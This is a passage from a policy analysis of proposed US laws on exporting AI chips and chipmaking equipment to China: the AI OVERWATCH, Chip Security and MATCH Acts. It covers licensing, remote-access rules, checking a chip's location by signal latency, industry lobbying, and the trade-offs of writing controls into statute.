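The Senate also appears to have changed the purpose of the review. Mast's text cancels every existing license for covered chips, including those BIS approved under the January rule. Banks's office describes the Senate version as putting that rule's controls into law. Its summary lists certifications about American supply, prohibited users and remote access, and does not mention canceling licenses. By May, BIS had approved licenses covering 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China. If the final bill keeps Mast's clause, it will cancel any of those licenses that are still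 unused.

The June text has no emergency waiver, although a president can waive the waiting period for arms sales. Khawam finds the omission defensible because it is hard to imagine an emergency that would require sending AI chips to China, Russia or Iran.

### Remote access and American cloud companies

The December text would also make Commerce require a license for remote access to AI chips, according to McGuire. BIS did much of this with its November 2026 rule, but a later administration could repeal that rule as quickly as BIS issued it. If Congress mandated the requirement by statute, outright repeal would be unlawful.

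How much a law protects the control depends on what it specifies. If Congress requires a license but sets no threshold, BIS could technically comply while raising the November rule's threshold of 12,000,000 TPP until almost no data center reached it.

Mast's June text would loosen licensing rules for American cloud companies abroad. A company that BIS designates a "trusted United States person" could install covered chips outside China and other arms-embargoed countries without the usual licenses. To qualify, a company would have to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States, limit ownership from countries of concern to 10%, check its customers and pass yearly audits. The exemption covers two sections of the export regulations but not section 744.24, which BIS added in November. A trusted company might therefore still need a license to rent a large number of chips to ByteDance.

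### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would direct Commerce to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips abroad, according to Faisal. Senator Tom Cotton's original bill, from May 2025, was stricter, giving Commerce 180 days to require location verification. Inventory monitoring could be as simple as software that counts the chips in a data center, so allowing it as an alternative would give Commerce and the companies more flexibility.

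A chip's location can be checked without GPS. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the time for the round trip sets a maximum distance:

Maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometers. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometers away, so a reply from there would take at least 38 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer without stealing its key.

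This would have been useful in the Megaspeed case, where Nvidia's employees found crates in Malaysia that they could not open. Chips do not reply if they are in a crate or if someone has disconnected them to hide them. A missing reply would not prove smuggling, but BIS would know which buyers to visit.

A chip in Malaysia passes a location check even if a Chinese company is using it over a network, so the act works best alongside controls on remote access.

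Nvidia has already started a version of inventory monitoring. Shortly before Huang's Senate hearing, it announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits. That suggests the requirement is practical. But Nvidia can change its policy at any time, and a legal requirement would also apply to AMD and other sellers.

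### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. It would give partner governments 150 days to align their controls with those of the United States.

The United States has leverage over these companies because their machines depend on American technology. ASML, for example, makes light sources in San Diego for its machines. According to McGuire, the final text would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical advanced tools that companies can now sell to China.

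Negotiators softened the servicing provision. Earlier language would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted tools in China, but the December version would allow it with an American license. Chipmaking machines need regular maintenance and spare parts, so a ban could have reduced the output of factories China has already equipped. The license requirement would leave BIS to decide whether to allow servicing, although the three bills are otherwise meant to limit its discretion.

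The change probably made the bill easier for allies to accept. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year, and the Dutch government would have to explain to voters why a company should abandon customers it had supplied legally. The 150-day deadline is short for governments that may have to amend their own regulations. If they miss it, the United States may have to choose between restricting an ally's companies and not enforcing the deadline.

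### Who wants the bills and who does not

The measures have bipartisan support. Banks and Elizabeth Warren led the effort in the Senate, and Warren backs all three measures. FDD Action, an advocacy group that favors a hard line on China, argued in January that Congress should review AI chip exports as it has reviewed arms sales since 1976 (2026). According to Rocco's *Senate NDAA takes major step to strengthen AI chip export controls*, Americans for Responsible Innovation endorsed all three bills. Some AI developers also want tighter controls. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has compared selling chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea."

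These developers have a commercial interest too, since they compete with Chinese companies that would use the chips. Microsoft, which buys large numbers of AI chips, supported the GAIN AI Act, while Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it, according to Nextgov's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025). The July report on Banks's website described significant opposition across the technology industry to all three current bills.

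Nvidia's position has shifted, at least in tone. Huang publicly opposed the AI OVERWATCH Act in early 2026. At the December hearing, Banks said Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his earlier bill and asked Huang why he now claimed to support it. Huang still argues that China should be able to buy older American chips.

The ban would cost Nvidia less now than when Mast introduced the bill. The company has stopped selling H200s in China and has told investors to expect no revenue there, though it still made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China last quarter. AMD has a similar interest because its MI325X would face the same review as the H200, but most of the public argument has been about Nvidia.

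In January, around a dozen conservative influencers posted very similar attacks on the AI OVERWATCH Act within two days, and two of them made the same typo. The similarities suggest a coordinated campaign. Mast blamed Nvidia, but Nvidia has not confirmed any connection, and the publication that documented the posts did not identify who paid for them.

The White House helped defeat the GAIN AI Act in 2025. In January 2026 its AI adviser, David Sacks, replied "Correct" to a post calling the AI OVERWATCH Act an assault on presidential authority. By mid-July the administration had not taken a public position on the three bills. Banks has made it easier for Trump to sign by describing the ban as an extension of the president's own policy. Vetoing the bill would also mean vetoing the year's defense policy.

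### What a statute gains and loses

The executive branch took 38 days to open the way for H200 sales, while Mast's response had been before Congress for 355 days when Rogers released the final text. During that time, BIS approved hundreds of thousands of chips for China. Congress is too slow to respond to each new product, and it needed a scandal at Nvidia to move even this fast.

A president cannot easily undo what Congress passes. The Trump administration relaxed or suspended three controls between April 2025 and January 2026, two of them during negotiations with China. If the law banned Blackwell exports to China, Trump could not offer the chips in the next round of talks, and Chinese officials would know that. He would lose a bargaining tool, but China would also have less to gain by threatening to restrict minerals.

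An export control written into law can stay in force after it has stopped serving its purpose. In the fiscal 1999 defense bill, Congress moved commercial satellites from Commerce's control to the stricter arms-export rules because of worries about China. It did not let the president move them back until the fiscal 2013 bill, after American manufacturers had complained for years that the rules drove away foreign customers.

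Khawam argues for applying notice and review to the fastest chips too, instead of banning them outright, because a process can adapt as circumstances change. But congressional review of arms sales has never blocked a sale in 50 years, so review alone is unlikely to stop a president who has already decided to sell chips. Review works better for the H200, where Congress wants information and some influence, than for chips that most members do not want China to have at all.

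The bill sets a minimum level of control, so BIS could still tighten controls overnight with a letter or a rule under its existing powers. If BIS adds chips to entry 3A090, the June text's reference to that entry may automatically extend the review to them, though lawyers could argue that Congress meant the entry as it stood when the law passed. If BIS narrowed the entry, the bill's fixed numbers would remain. The bill would therefore give supporters of strict controls a rule that is harder to loosen than to tighten, which BIS's own procedures have failed to provide.

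After the 24 months, the June text would let BIS relax the limits if it consulted Congress, updated the strategy, found no harm to national security and won a majority vote of the interagency committee that hears license disputes. Commerce could not relax the limits on its own, although it can settle those disputes on its own.

These powers only partly solve the problem of outdated limits, because BIS would have no duty to use them. If the administration delivered its strategy in March 2027, the TPP limit of 21,000 could not change before March 2029. Huawei had planned to release its Ascend 970, with a TPP of about 32,000, in late 2028. If Huawei could make that chip in large numbers, the United States would be banning sales of chips slower than those China already had.

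The 18-month ban largely avoids this risk by ending first, in mid-2028, but it gives up most of the permanence that justified passing a law. Congress could preserve more of that permanence and still limit the risk by extending the ban until a fixed date after the next president takes office and requiring BIS to report every year on whether the limits still make sense. The strategy already has to include a comparison of Chinese and American chip production for 2026 and 2027, so BIS would have initial figures to update.
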